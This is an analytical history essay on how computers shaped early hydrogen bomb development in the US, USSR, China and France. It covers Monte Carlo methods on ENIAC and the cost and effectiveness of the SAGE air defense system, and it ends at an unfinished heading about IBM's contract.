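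Omissions of this kind mattered more because, by the best estimates of the time, the Super's fuel would produce about as much energy as it lost. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the fuel produces 100 units of energy and loses 105, so it cools and stops burning. If the model leaves out one process that carries off 10 units, the calculated loss falls to 95 and the model wrongly shows the fuel continuing to burn.

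The calculation did not settle whether the Super would work. At a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946, most of those working on it still believed that some version would explode, but they accepted that showing this would take much more study. For the fission bomb, a modest number of laboratory measurements and some fairly simple theory had been enough to show that an explosion was possible. Mark argues that proving the Super feasible required a huge calculation, because a failed test might mean only that the designers had picked the wrong version.

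### How a Monte Carlo calculation works

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, thought of a different way to use computers in 1946, while playing solitaire as he recovered from brain surgery. The chance of winning a game is extremely hard to work out by formula, but anyone can estimate it by dealing a hundred hands and counting the wins.

Neutrons moving through a lump of uranium pose a similar problem. The physicists knew the probability of each thing that could happen to a neutron next, but the number of possible sequences of events grew too fast for any formula to handle. They could instead pick each event at random according to its probability and follow the neutron until it disappeared.

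A toy version needs only random digits from 0 to 9. Say that a neutron escapes on 0, 1 or 2, and an atom absorbs it on 3 or 4. On 5 or 6 it bounces, and draws again. On 7, 8 or 9 it splits an atom, which ends its own history and releases two new neutrons. Ten histories might go like this:

| Neutron | Digits drawn | What happens | New neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Splits an atom | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | Escapes | 0 |
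| 3 | 5, 9 | Bounces, splits an atom | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Absorbed | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Escapes | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | Splits an atom | 2 |
| 7 | 6, 3 | Bounces, absorbed | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | Escapes | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | Splits an atom | 2 |
| 10 | 5, 6, 1 | Bounces twice, escapes | 0 |

Ten neutrons have produced eight, a ratio of 0.8. The reaction dies out if the ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In this toy example, the exact ratio can be calculated directly. Bounces only delay the outcome, so they can be ignored. Three of the eight digits that decide the outcome stand for splitting an atom, which releases two neutrons, so the exact ratio is 3/8 × 2 = 0.75.

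The estimate was close partly by luck. With ten histories the typical error here is about 0.3, so the true ratio could easily have been above 1. With 100 histories the error falls to about 0.1, and with 10,000 to about 0.01. Each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many histories, so the method was not much use before electronic computers.

In ENIAC's version, the chances depended on the neutron's speed and the material around it. The program sorted speeds into ten bands and looked up the chances among 160 stored values. It made random numbers by squaring a long number and keeping the middle digits. With four digits, for example, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227 as the next number. Squaring was much faster than reading random numbers from cards.

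A punched card recorded each neutron's position, direction and speed. ENIAC read a card, followed the neutron up to a set moment, which the team called a census, and punched a new card. Operators sorted the output, fed the products of any fissions back through, then made a new deck of 100 cards for the next period by copying or discarding cards. A bigger deck would have made the calculation more accurate but slower.

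### What the Monte Carlo runs changed

Klara von Neumann and Metropolis began the first run in earnest on April 28, 1948, and it was over by May 10. ENIAC worked through seven problems and 160 censuses and punched more than 20,000 cards. It produced results for only about half of the scheduled hours, and more time was lost to hardware faults than to coding errors. John von Neumann called the method "a 100% success".

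These seven problems were mainly a test of technique. Actual weapons calculations began with the second run, in October and November, which produced about 100,000 cards. Fitzpatrick, who worked from classified progress reports for a longer study, found that all the Los Alamos Monte Carlo work on ENIAC in 1948 and 1949 concerned fission weapons. This account seems safer than that of Summerscales, who writes that the method was first used for the hydrogen bomb.

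The immediate benefit was smaller than von Neumann's verdict suggests. In February 1949 Ulam reported that one of the autumn problems was wrong and that somebody would have to run it again. Mark complained in a progress report that ENIAC had "not advanced beyond an experimental stage" in serious computation for the laboratory. He had grumbled the previous spring about the machine's slow conversion.

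The method lasted much longer. It let designers compare proposals on paper without using up scarce uranium and plutonium, and later versions of the ENIAC program ran for years at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Los Alamos had exclusive use of the cards from its runs, but the method was the most useful thing to come out of them, and the laboratory did not keep it to itself. Ulam promoted the general idea in public lectures while the weapons results stayed secret, so physicists, chemists and planners elsewhere soon had it too.

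### Ulam and Everett's hand calculation

By late 1949 Los Alamos had spent more than a year preparing a full calculation of the Super for a computer that von Neumann was building in Princeton. The computer was far behind schedule, and in December the laboratory suspended the preparations because they had got so far ahead of it.

It turned to the narrower question of how much tritium the Super would need to ignite. Tritium came from nuclear reactors and was very expensive, so the answer would show whether the bomb was affordable. Nobody had a firm figure. Teller's 1947 estimate was about twice the amount that the April 1946 conference had assumed, but by autumn 1949 many people again expected that very little would be enough. Mark describes these estimates as somewhat subjective.

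One group began preparing the tritium problem for ENIAC, which they expected to take six months. At the same time, Ulam and Cornelius Everett, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, started a simpler version by hand, with slide rules and human assistants. They wanted a rough answer sooner and hoped the difficulties they met would help the people preparing the machine version.

Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett began their hand calculation by assuming a modest amount of tritium. They were about halfway through when President Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. Before the end of February they could see that the amount was not nearly enough. They stopped, wrote up the result on March 9 and started again with a larger amount. The machine version began running on ENIAC at the beginning of June, and its results that summer supported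 their finding.

Von Neumann estimated that doing the whole Super problem by hand would take 100 people four years. Ulam and Everett got a useful answer in under three months because they had picked a much smaller question, and because the fuel fell so far short of igniting that a crude method was enough to show it. The same method would not have helped if energy gains and losses had nearly balanced.

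They had not shown that the Super was impossible. More tritium or a better arrangement might still have worked, at added expense. In May 1950 Teller wrote to von Neumann that the laboratory was in a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about the design, and he blamed the lack of fast computers. He had some motive to blame the computers because his own design was in trouble, but he was right that nobody had done the full calculation.

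### Did computing hold up the hydrogen bomb?

The United States first tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, ten years after Teller took up the idea. The bomb used a different design, developed from proposals by Ulam and Teller in early 1951. Fitzpatrick begins her article by attributing the delay to many causes, especially a lack of adequate instruments, including computers. That explanation is easier to defend than the one she gives by the end, which attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of computing power.

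Mark's history has good evidence that computing was a serious limit. He lists how long Los Alamos took over the years to run one example of a standard calculation, the implosion of a fission bomb:

| Equipment | Year | Staff time | Time from decision to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 601 | 1945 | 9 months | 3 months |
| IBM 601 | 1947 | 5 months | 2 months |
| IBM 602 | 1950 | 2 months | 6 weeks |
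| MANIAC | 1952 | 2–3 days | 2 days |
| IBM 701 | 1954 | 2–3 days | 1–2 days |

MANIAC, the laboratory's own electronic computer, began useful work in the spring of 1952. Between 1950 and 1952, the wait for a calculation of this size shrank more than twentyfold. A modern hydrogen bomb needed several such calculations, so with the older equipment a designer would have waited months to learn whether each change was an improvement. The suspended preparations of December 1949 are even more direct evidence that computing limited the work, because people had done nearly all they could on that piece of it without a computer.

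But the same table also shows how much depended on people. From 1945 to 1947, better technique cut staff time by almost half with the same equipment. Robert Richtmyer and his colleagues took about two years to prepare a detailed calculation of a fission explosion, which the hydrogen bomb work needed as its starting point. It then ran on an IBM machine in New York early in 1950. Los Alamos had only eight staff theorists at the end of 1946 and 22 at the end of 1949, and they gave only about half their attention to immediate weapons problems. In August 1950, Teller and the physicist John Wheeler called theoretical analysis, which covers both thinkers and machines, a major bottleneck.

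Scarce materials and other priorities also limited work on fusion. In 1946 the laboratory thought that a serious program would need more tritium than existing reactors could make in any useful time, and probably a new reactor. It also urgently needed to improve the country's few fission bombs. Until 1950 only about two of its fifty or so experimental and engineering groups worked mainly on fusion.

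The computers are hard to blame, mainly because the design under study, the Super, was poor. With a faster machine in 1947, Los Alamos could have learned sooner that the Super had serious problems. It might then have looked for an alternative earlier, but the machine could not have supplied one. Ulam had the idea behind the new design in January 1951, after a year of discouraging results and before any of the fast new computers had contributed much to the project. Fitzpatrick suggests that this design appealed partly because it was easier to calculate. That may be true, but it also looked much more likely to work.

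Computing made its clearest difference after the idea for the new design. Los Alamos did essentially all the calculations for the 1952 test between mid-1951 and mid-1952. For part of 1952, Los Alamos and Wheeler's group in Princeton had three computers working on the design more or less full-time: MANIAC, a UNIVAC in Philadelphia and a government machine in Washington called SEAC. Mark says the program would have taken "many more years" without them, but he will not say it would have been impossible.

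That judgment deserves some caution because Mark ran the division whose pace was in dispute, and he published his history to correct what he considered a common false impression of its work. Blaming the late arrival of computers suited the laboratory. Fitzpatrick uses his account as a source, so her agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Still, the calculation times are specific, and they are better evidence that computers saved years on the successful design than that waiting for computers was what delayed the bomb until 1952.

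Von Neumann's Princeton computer did not start on the Super problem until February 1953, three months after the test of the rival design. Running eight hours a day for about three or four months, it did roughly as much arithmetic as Los Alamos had done in the previous ten years, not counting MANIAC's work. Fitzpatrick does not consider this a full calculation of the Super, and dates the first one to the late 1960s.

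## Did countries with weaker computers fall behind on the hydrogen bomb?

Four other countries built hydrogen bombs in the sixteen years after the American test of 1952, and their computers differed a great deal, so the five programs form a rough natural experiment. If computing power had determined how fast the programs moved, countries with weaker computers should have taken longer to get from their first fission bomb to their first thermonuclear bomb, one that gets a substantial part of its energy from fusion. Most of the dates below come from *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008).

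| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval | Computers used in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | Punched-card machines and visits to ENIAC, then MANIAC and two others |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 or November 1955 | 4 years, or 6 years 3 months | Human calculators, then also the Strela computer for the 1955 bomb |
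| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | – |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 or June 1967 | 2 years 2 months, or 2 years 8 months | A small share of one computer, then about 100 days on another |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | American machines, including an IBM Stretch |

Billaud and Journé date Britain's tests but do not describe its computers, so Britain adds little to the comparison. The order of the other four countries is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts. France took longest, although it had an IBM Stretch, the fastest computer in the world when it was introduced in 1961. China was quickest, with very little computer time. The Soviet Union took less time than the United States, whichever Soviet test counts as its first hydrogen bomb.

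The American lead over the Soviet Union also shrank, from about four years for the fission bomb to either nine months or three years for the hydrogen bomb, depending again on which test counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

These computers were weak only by the standards of their day. China's machines of 1965 were probably faster than anything Los Alamos had used in 1950, so China's quick progress on the hydrogen bomb does not show that a country could have built one without electronic computers. The Soviet device of 1953 comes closest to a test of whether a country could.

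### Which Soviet test counts?

The single-stage device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT (400 kilotons), about twenty times the force of the Nagasaki bomb. The bomb it tested in November 1955 had two stages, like the American device of 1952 and later hydrogen bombs. American experts have usually counted only the 1955 bomb as a hydrogen bomb, because designers could keep increasing the power of two-stage bombs but not of the 1953 type.

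In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) attribute this judgment partly to politics. In the early 1950s American scientists and officials were arguing over whether the United States had wasted its lead, and the answer depended partly on whether the Soviet Union already had a hydrogen bomb. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, asked whether the 1953 Soviet device should be called a hydrogen bomb, answered "Well, why not?" Like the American device, it got about a fifth of its energy from fusion. An aircraft could have carried it, while the American device was an experimental apparatus weighing about 80 tons.

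The 1955 date is fairer for comparing the two countries' progress, because by then both had solved the same problem. The 1953 device is more interesting evidence about computing. Edward Teller had proposed a similar design in 1946, and the United States had set it aside. According to Wellerstein and Geist, one drawback was that its behavior was extremely hard to calculate with the computers of the time. The Soviet Union, with weaker computers, calculated its own version well enough to build it. But the Americans had other reasons for losing interest, chiefly that the design could not easily reach the enormous yields they wanted.

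### How the Soviet Union calculated its bombs

Designers of the first Soviet fission bombs could use averages, such as the average temperature of the main charge. Averages were not accurate enough for the 1953 device, so it needed much larger calculations. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, describes how the designers there divided the work among groups in Moscow. One group calculated how the materials would move, and other groups, including those of the physicist Lev Landau and the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov, used its results as their starting figures. At the end of 1951 the government ordered Landau and several other leading scientists to concentrate on the project. Archive documents published in *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Kiselev, 2008) also suggest that Landau was important to the calculations for both the atomic and the hydrogen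 bomb.

Some of the groups' most useful work was mathematical. To calculate an explosion, people divide time into short steps and work out each step from the one before, and every step introduces small errors. If a method makes an existing error grow by 10 percent at each step, after 100 steps the error is nearly 14,000 times its original size and the answer is worthless. With a method that shrinks the error at each step, it eventually becomes negligible. Landau's and Tikhonov's groups worked out how to keep such errors under control, as von Neumann did independently in the United States. Even so, the two groups did not overcome the worst difficulties with the 1953 device until 1952.

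The Soviet designers' forecasts were fairly accurate. They predicted 300 kilotons, give or take 100, for the 1953 test, and the result was at the top of that range. The 1955 bomb's yield was about 10 percent above their most likely figure. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, American forecasts for the 1954 tests were wrong by a factor of two or more. The largest of those explosions reached 15 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), when its designers had expected 6.

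Goncharov, who worked on the 1955 bomb himself and is plainly proud of the Soviet record, says that part of the American error came from a fuel whose nuclear properties nobody had studied well enough. Neither a faster computer nor a better team of human calculators could have supplied the missing measurement, so this part of the error doesn't show that careful people had beaten fast machines.

Soviet mathematicians used an electronic computer, the Strela, for many of the calculations for the two-stage bomb tested in 1955. Hand calculation therefore mattered less for that test than for the 1953 one.

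### China's hundred days in Shanghai

China began theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb at the end of 1960, almost four years before it tested a fission bomb. The physicist Yu Min soon joined and became the leading figure in a group of thirty to forty people. The group shared one computer with other nuclear weapons work, which took 95 percent of the machine's time, according to Peking University's *Outstanding Alumnus Yu Min dies at 93* (2019). That left the group about eight hours a week, even if the machine ran day and night. Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* says the computer was a 104-type machine, built with vacuum tubes, and that the group's other main tools were a slide rule and a blackboard. China Daily (2019) adds that Yu memorized data to save time and calculated with colleagues using pencils and slide rules. Obituary writers had reason to stress a national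 hero's hardships, but the last two accounts agree that the group did some of its calculations by hand.

The group wrote 69 research reports in four years without finding a workable design. In February 1965, after Premier Zhou Enlai had complained that five years was too long to wait, the government set a target of testing a hydrogen bomb in 1968. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) describes how designers tried several approaches over the next five months and rejected each one. They ruled out a proposal much like the American Super because, in Monte Carlo simulations, it always used up more energy than it produced.

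In late September 1965 Yu and more than fifty colleagues went to Shanghai, where they worked in shifts around the clock in a computer room until early January. The computers were so unreliable that the physicists had to check each calculation by hand. Their official task was to enlarge a type of bomb they already understood. Yu thought this would never lead to a true hydrogen bomb and kept working on the general problem.

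One day a programmer entered a figure wrongly, and the computer predicted an explosion of three megatons. People in the room shouted that they had found a new world. Working out why the mistake had led to such a large predicted explosion gave the group an important clue to what a real design would need.

On October 29 Yu explained a new approach to a colleague. Three days later they tested it on the Shanghai computer, a J501, and the result matched what Yu expected. The Monte Carlo team then wrote a special program in a week, a job that normally took a month or two. The program ran for three full days, and its results supported the approach.

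China's success is therefore poor evidence that computers did not matter. *The Development and Innovation of the First Supercomputer YH-1 in China*, a history of a later machine, calls the computer critical to the country's atomic and hydrogen bombs. The Shanghai episode fits that description, because without the J501 Yu would have waited much longer to find out whether the idea was sound. It also suggests that a small amount of computing could be enough, since a group that had already spent four years learning the physics needed only about a hundred days on an unreliable machine.

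### The quarrel at Limeil

France had far better equipment. Pierre Billaud directed the weapons laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, and his article with Venance Journé is partly a memoir. By 1965 the scientists there knew that hydrogen bombs worked and roughly how large and powerful the American ones were. They had American computers more powerful than any from the late 1940s, although the United States was refusing to sell France some of its newest machines. But they had no workable idea for a design.

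In June 1965 the head of the laboratory's fusion branch proposed using all the available computing power to develop a new code, a program for simulating how a bomb would behave. He said this was the only way to be sure of solving the problem, and some of the scientists believed the existing codes were wrong or inadequate. Billaud refused, partly because the laboratory had other weapons to design. He also thought the problem was conceptual, because nobody knew how to build the bomb and simulating a bad design more exactly would not fix it. When the branch head kept demanding all the computers, Billaud removed him.

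The branch head's worry was reasonable, because faulty codes could have made a good design look bad on paper and led the scientists to discard it. Two tests in the autumn of 1966 were disappointing as steps toward a hydrogen bomb, but they confirmed that the codes and the data in them were sound. That supports Billaud's decision, though Billaud and Journé don't name the branch head or give his side of the quarrel. Billaud also had his own record to defend, having lost the directorship in 1966 when the government grew impatient.

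Billaud did want computer time, but to learn which physical conditions would make the fuel burn well. He and the new branch head, Luc Dagens, needed many runs on the Stretch for this, and the runs produced new insights by the end of 1965. Early in 1967, an engineer noticed a result in other calculations that he could not explain. Colleagues worked out the cause, and in April one of them, Michel Carayol, used it as the basis of the design that France eventually tested. In both China and France, a strange result from a computer helped people toward the central idea, although neither group had been running the machine to look for it.

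For five months after that, hardly anyone at Limeil took up Carayol's design. He had described it in a very short note and did little to promote it. Dagens thought it would work but carried on with his own designs, and Billaud admits that he was hesitant too. In September, a meeting finally added it to the tests planned for the following summer, alongside two of Dagens's designs. Two weeks later, William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research, passed on information that convinced the French that Carayol was right, and they immediately dropped the other two designs. Billaud estimates that this information saved a month or two. More computing power would have done little to shorten the five-month delay, because it happened when almost nobody was paying attention to the right design.

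### What else differed between the countries

Every country after the United States knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and this could reduce the amount of calculation it needed to do. Soviet scientists had spent years on a design like the Super and abandoned it around the beginning of 1954. On March 1 of that year the United States carried out the 15-megaton test. Goncharov writes that the news convinced Soviet designers that an effective method existed, and that it could not be a version of either design they had been working on. They could then stop calculating variations on the wrong designs, and they found the principle of the two-stage bomb in March and April.

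The value of spying is harder to judge. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed accounts of American thinking up to 1946. Goncharov says this intelligence helped the country catch up. Wellerstein and Geist, using documents Russia released later, conclude that it was of limited value and produced neither the 1953 nor the 1955 design. The two views are partly compatible, because the American ideas of 1946 centered on the Super, which did not work. Fuchs's reports probably do more to explain why the Soviet program began when it did than how it succeeded.

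Chinese scientists started from a Soviet model of a simpler weapon, though Zhang says that China built its hydrogen bomb without foreign help. Nobody has established how they got the model. Fuchs may also have talked to a leading Chinese physicist in 1959. Open sources helped little. Researchers went through every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 and found only one relevant sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Teller's without saying what the idea was.

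Political priority varied even more. Until 1966 the French defense ministry refused to pay for research on the hydrogen bomb, because it wanted simpler warheads for aircraft and submarines. President de Gaulle accepted this until it became clear that China might build one first. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968 and asked a minister, "Are we going to let the Chinese get ahead of us?" A year later the Chinese heard a rumor that France might test in 1967, and moved their full-scale test forward by three months.

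It therefore makes sense to measure each country's time from when its government made the hydrogen bomb a priority, and to note separately when its scientists found the central idea. The American and Soviet dates for the idea are the ones Chernyshev uses.

| Country | Government decision | Months from decision to idea | Months from idea to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1950 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
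| Soviet Union (1955 bomb) | February 1950 | 48 | 21 | 69 |
| China (December 1966 test) | February 1965 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| France | January 1966 | 14 | 17 | 31 |

Counted this way, France was slightly faster than the United States. For most of France's eight and a half years, its government was not asking for a hydrogen bomb. The starting dates are debatable, since scientists in all four countries had already been thinking about the problem, the Americans for eight years. The time from idea to test is a firmer measure, and it varied surprisingly little, from 14 to 21 months. All four countries used electronic computers at that stage, so we can't conclude from these figures that any of them could have done without one, but having a much better computer seems to have made little difference to the schedule.

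The Soviet Union fits this pattern least well. It had the weakest computers in the early 1950s and took four years to find the idea, so a shortage of computing may have held it back. But its theorists spent most of that time preparing the 1953 device. In November 1953 the government committed them to developing a more powerful version. Goncharov says this distracted them from the two-stage design.

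Goncharov also believes that the United States lost several years because the physics was so complex and the country lacked adequate "analytical capabilities", a phrase that seems to cover both theory and calculation. The other countries' experience does not prove him wrong, because only the Americans had to find the idea without knowing that a workable one existed, and to rule out the Super without anyone else's success as a hint to look elsewhere. A shortage of computing probably delays the first country to attempt something more than it delays those that follow.

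### What faster computers were good for later

The early record offers little support for the idea that faster computers also let countries develop weapons with fewer tests. The Soviet Union's 1953 device was its fourth nuclear explosion, and the United States had already carried out 34 by then. China's full-scale hydrogen bomb was only its sixth explosion. The United States had the most computing and tested the most, presumably because it had more money, material and designs to try. Designers also couldn't simply replace explosions with simulations because, as the French tests of 1966 show, they needed explosions to find out whether the simulations were right. Computers may have reduced the number of tests needed in later decades, when designers had a long record of results to check their codes against, but the histories of these first bombs can't establish that.

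There is better evidence that computers became important for refining weapons after a country had its first hydrogen bomb. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, writes that weapons design came to depend heavily on computing. In 1990 China had only one supercomputer that could simulate the flow of a weapon's materials in two dimensions, which takes much more computation than the one-dimensional calculations of the 1940s. The machine, Galaxy-2, was still at the factory in Changsha that had built it, 1,300 kilometers from the designers in Beijing. The designers were preparing advanced designs for tests in 1992 and traveled back and forth to use it until Beijing got a second one in 1993. Their predecessors had managed with slide rules and a few hours of machine time a week, but their goal had been to get a hydrogen bomb to work at all, not to refine one.

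## What did the SAGE air defense system buy, and who benefited?

Air defense needed computers that ran around the clock and answered within seconds, whereas weapons designers could wait days for an answer. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid for more than fifty such computers as part of SAGE. The system would probably have stopped only a minority of attacking bombers, and Soviet missiles could have wrecked it before the bombers arrived. IBM, which built the computers, benefited much more from the project than the Air Force did.

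### From radar return to interceptor

Before SAGE, air defense controllers worked with slide rules and marked flight paths in grease pencil on plexiglas boards. Under SAGE, if a coastal radar picked up an aircraft approaching New England in 1959, a machine at the radar site turned the echo into digits and sent them over a telephone line to a direction center, a windowless concrete blockhouse. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by SAGE developers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, reports that the line carried 1,300 pulses a second.

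At the center, the message went onto a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stored data until the computer was ready for it. The equipment recorded the message's arrival time, because the computer might not read it for several seconds. For an aircraft flying at 480 miles an hour, an uncorrected delay of ten seconds would have made the computed position wrong by more than a mile.

The computer converted reports from many radars to a single map grid and linked successive reports into a track, which gave the aircraft's speed and heading. It stored the east–west and north–south parts of each position in one 32-bit word and did the same arithmetic on both at once, which nearly doubled its speed on this kind of work.

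The track then appeared on an operator's 19-inch screen, which refreshed every two and a half seconds. The operator could select it with a light gun and compare it with the flight plans on file. If the aircraft's position matched a plan, allowing for weather and pilot error, it counted as friendly. If it didn't match and nobody could identify the aircraft by radio, an interceptor took off within minutes to look at it.

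The computer worked out where the interceptor would meet the bomber. In a made-up example, a bomber is 200 miles from the interceptor's base and flying straight toward it at 8 miles a minute. An interceptor flying at 12 miles a minute closes the gap at 20 miles a minute, so they meet after 10 minutes, 120 miles from the base. If the bomber turned, the computer had to find a new meeting point and send the pilot a new course. It sent guidance by radio, and the F-106 interceptor could follow it automatically. Officers at the center still decided which aircraft to attack and with what, which is why the system was called "semi-automatic". If the bomber crossed into another center's area, the first center's computer passed the track to the second's.

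### Running short of machine time

At the end of 1953, the Air Defense Command, which was to run SAGE for the Air Force, planned 46 direction centers. It cut the number as engineers found that each computer could handle more radars, and as budgets tightened. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs 1986), a memoir by one of the MIT engineers, counts 23 sectors when the system was complete in 1963, each with its own center. IBM's count of 27 centers probably includes some of the separate combat centers, which supervised several sectors.

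A direction center had more than a hundred Air Force staff at its consoles and two computers with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes between them. The air defense program had 75,000 instructions, about nine times as many as the main memory could hold, so the computer kept the program on its drums and read in one block at a time, running every routine at least once a minute. The Computer History Museum puts SAGE's software at about a million instructions, which presumably includes testing and support programs.

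In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT laboratory that designed SAGE, admitted that the master program was nearly a year late. An official Air Force history, McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, attributes the delay to a shortage of qualified programmers and too little time on the laboratory's one prototype computer. The Air Force arranged for another computer to go to Santa Monica, California, where the RAND Corporation was doing much of the programming. Even the best-funded computing project in the world was short of machine time, because its programmers needed the same scarce machines they were programming.

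The early computers also had too little memory, so they could track only about 100 aircraft at once, while the specification called for 400. Some Air Force officials wanted to slow production until a larger memory was ready, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defenses, wanted SAGE running as soon as possible at whatever capacity it had. IBM developed a memory eight times as large, and by 1961 the computer at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey could track 400 aircraft.

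### What did it cost?

The most often repeated estimate, $8 billion to $12 billion, has no official source. I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #9* attributes it to civilians and says that neither IBM nor the government ever released production costs. But the government later declassified some planning figures, which are much lower. The November 1958 figure below comes from a second official history, McMullen's *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*.

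| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.13 billion | January 1954 | 46 direction centers | McMullen |
| $2.2 billion | November 1958 | SAGE as then under construction, to mid-1964 | McMullen |
| $8 billion | Retrospective | Whole system, including 56 computers at $30 million each | IBM |
| Over $10 billion | Retrospective | Whole system, with no breakdown | Computer History Museum |
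| $8–12 billion | Retrospective | "Total development cost", with no breakdown | I-Connect007 |
| $20 billion | October 1953 | Five years of improvements to all air defenses | McMullen |

The two official estimates for SAGE probably cover the centers and their equipment but not the cost of running them. The Air Force first told Congress that the telephone bill alone might exceed $200 million a year, then lowered that figure to $148 million after regulators approved a bulk rate. But ten years of telephone bills would raise the 1958 estimate only to about $3.7 billion. A total of $8 billion or more must also include other large costs, such as radars, interceptors, missiles or years of wages, and neither IBM nor the museum says which.

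IBM's price of $30 million per computer also looks too high. At that price, 56 computers would cost $1.7 billion, but SAGE brought IBM only about $500 million, according to *History of Computing #1* from Dr. Dobb's. That is about $9 million per computer, much closer to the Air Defense Command's 1954 estimate of $6.3 million. The $30 million may include installation and years of maintenance.

### How many bombers would it have stopped?

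In the summer of 1952, scientists meeting at MIT concluded that existing and planned defenses would destroy at best 20 percent of an attacking force. They thought a much better system could destroy 60 to 70 percent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, doubted that such a system was worth the money. He told Congress in March 1953 that any defense able to stop 25 percent of attackers was highly capable.

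By the standards of the Second World War, Vandenberg was right. A force that loses a quarter of its bombers on every raid has less than a quarter left after five. But a nuclear war might consist of one raid. If 250 bombers attacked and the defenders stopped a quarter of them, nearly 190 would get through. Even if the defenders stopped 70 percent, 75 would get through, and each could destroy a city.

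The best evidence of what the defenders could do comes from the Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1962. In the largest, on October 14, 1961, about 250 American and British bombers simulated a Soviet attack while the American and Canadian governments grounded civilian flights for 12 hours. The bombers came in waves at different heights, jamming radars and dropping chaff, metal-coated fiber that produces false echoes. About 1,800 fighters took part in the defense.

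The Defense Department would not publish the results. The claim that the defenders would have stopped about a quarter of the bombers comes from *This Is Only a Test*, a 2002 Smithsonian magazine article by Roger Mola. It draws on results that NORAD, the joint American-Canadian command, had kept secret until 1997. The article says "no more than one-fourth", so the figure is an upper limit. Popravak's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961* gives about 25 percent without naming a source, so it can't be treated as independent confirmation.

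The other results in Mola's article make the figure believable. Nearly half of the low-flying bombers escaped detection. Of the aircraft that radars detected, 40 percent later evaded the tracking radars by changing height or formation. If both rates applied to a low-flying force, only about 30 percent of it would have stayed on radar, before accounting for interceptor misses. SAGE tracked less than a third of the distance that aircraft flew within radar coverage. Chaff disrupted the system so badly that operators had to go back to tracking by hand.

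General Laurence Kuter, NORAD's commander, objected at the time to treating the exercise as a contest, and said that flight safety rules and the lack of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many of the results. The safety rules may have held back the defenders. But the lack of explosions almost certainly helped them, as did the height of the attack, since NORAD admitted that real enemies would fly lower than most of the bombers in the exercise. However, the Air Force was still installing SAGE in 1961, and the figure reflects the performance of the radars, fighters and missiles as well as the computers.

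The defenses did better against high-flying formations. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) found that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the tactics of America's bomber force. The force switched to single aircraft at low altitude and canceled designs for new high-altitude bombers, which its commanders would hardly have done if the defenses had posed no threat.

Still, a quarter is far below 60 to 70 percent, and not clearly better than the 20 percent that the scientists had expected in 1952 from defenses without SAGE. SAGE may still have helped, because the 20 percent was a forecast and the bombers of 1961 were faster and better at jamming.

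### The missiles arrive

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The first SAGE sector began operating in June 1958. SAGE could neither detect ballistic missiles nor direct weapons against them. Its centers were in conspicuous blockhouses, and McMullen writes that a handful of missiles could have crippled the country's defenses against bombers. An attacker could destroy the centers first and then send bombers.

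In October 1952 General Benjamin Chidlaw, then head of the Air Defense Command, suggested directing the scientists' proposals toward defense against ballistic missiles and using a simpler system against bombers in the meantime. He favored a University of Michigan design based on British display equipment. The Air Force dropped that design in May 1953 in favor of MIT's. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, argues that MIT won more through its connections and salesmanship than through its technology. That may be so, but nobody built the Michigan system on a large scale, so its performance against jamming is unknown.

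To protect SAGE, the Air Force planned ten underground centers with transistor computers, which IBM said would be seven times as fast. The Air Force expected the plan to add only $272 million to the cost, but canceled it in March 1960 to save money. A year later the Defense Department's research office advised keeping SAGE only as a "pre-battle system" and spending more on simpler controls that might survive an attack. By the mid-1960s NORAD listed 16 direction centers. The last SAGE computers ran until January 1984.

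### Was it still worth having?

SAGE never faced the attack it was built for, but it was useful in peacetime. Rozee's claim that it never worked is therefore too harsh. About 600 civilian flights approached the continent every day, and SAGE let controllers check each one against its flight plan. Soviet bombers regularly flew down the Atlantic, and American fighters went out to meet them.

The Soviet Union also had few long-range missiles at first, so bombers remained the larger threat for several years after Sputnik. Without air defenses, the continent would have been much easier to bomb, because crews could have flown high, where aircraft use less fuel, and carried bombs instead of jamming equipment. Partridge thought that SAGE, even with limited capacity, was a vast improvement on the manual system.

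Supporters can also argue that air defense discouraged an attack, but as Smithsonian magazine's *The Thin Aluminum Line* points out, nobody can say whether it did, or whether the Soviet Union ever seriously considered attacking. There is a good case for SAGE as a way of watching the sky, but a weak one for it as protection against a nuclear raid, which was the government's reason for approving it.

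### How IBM won the contract

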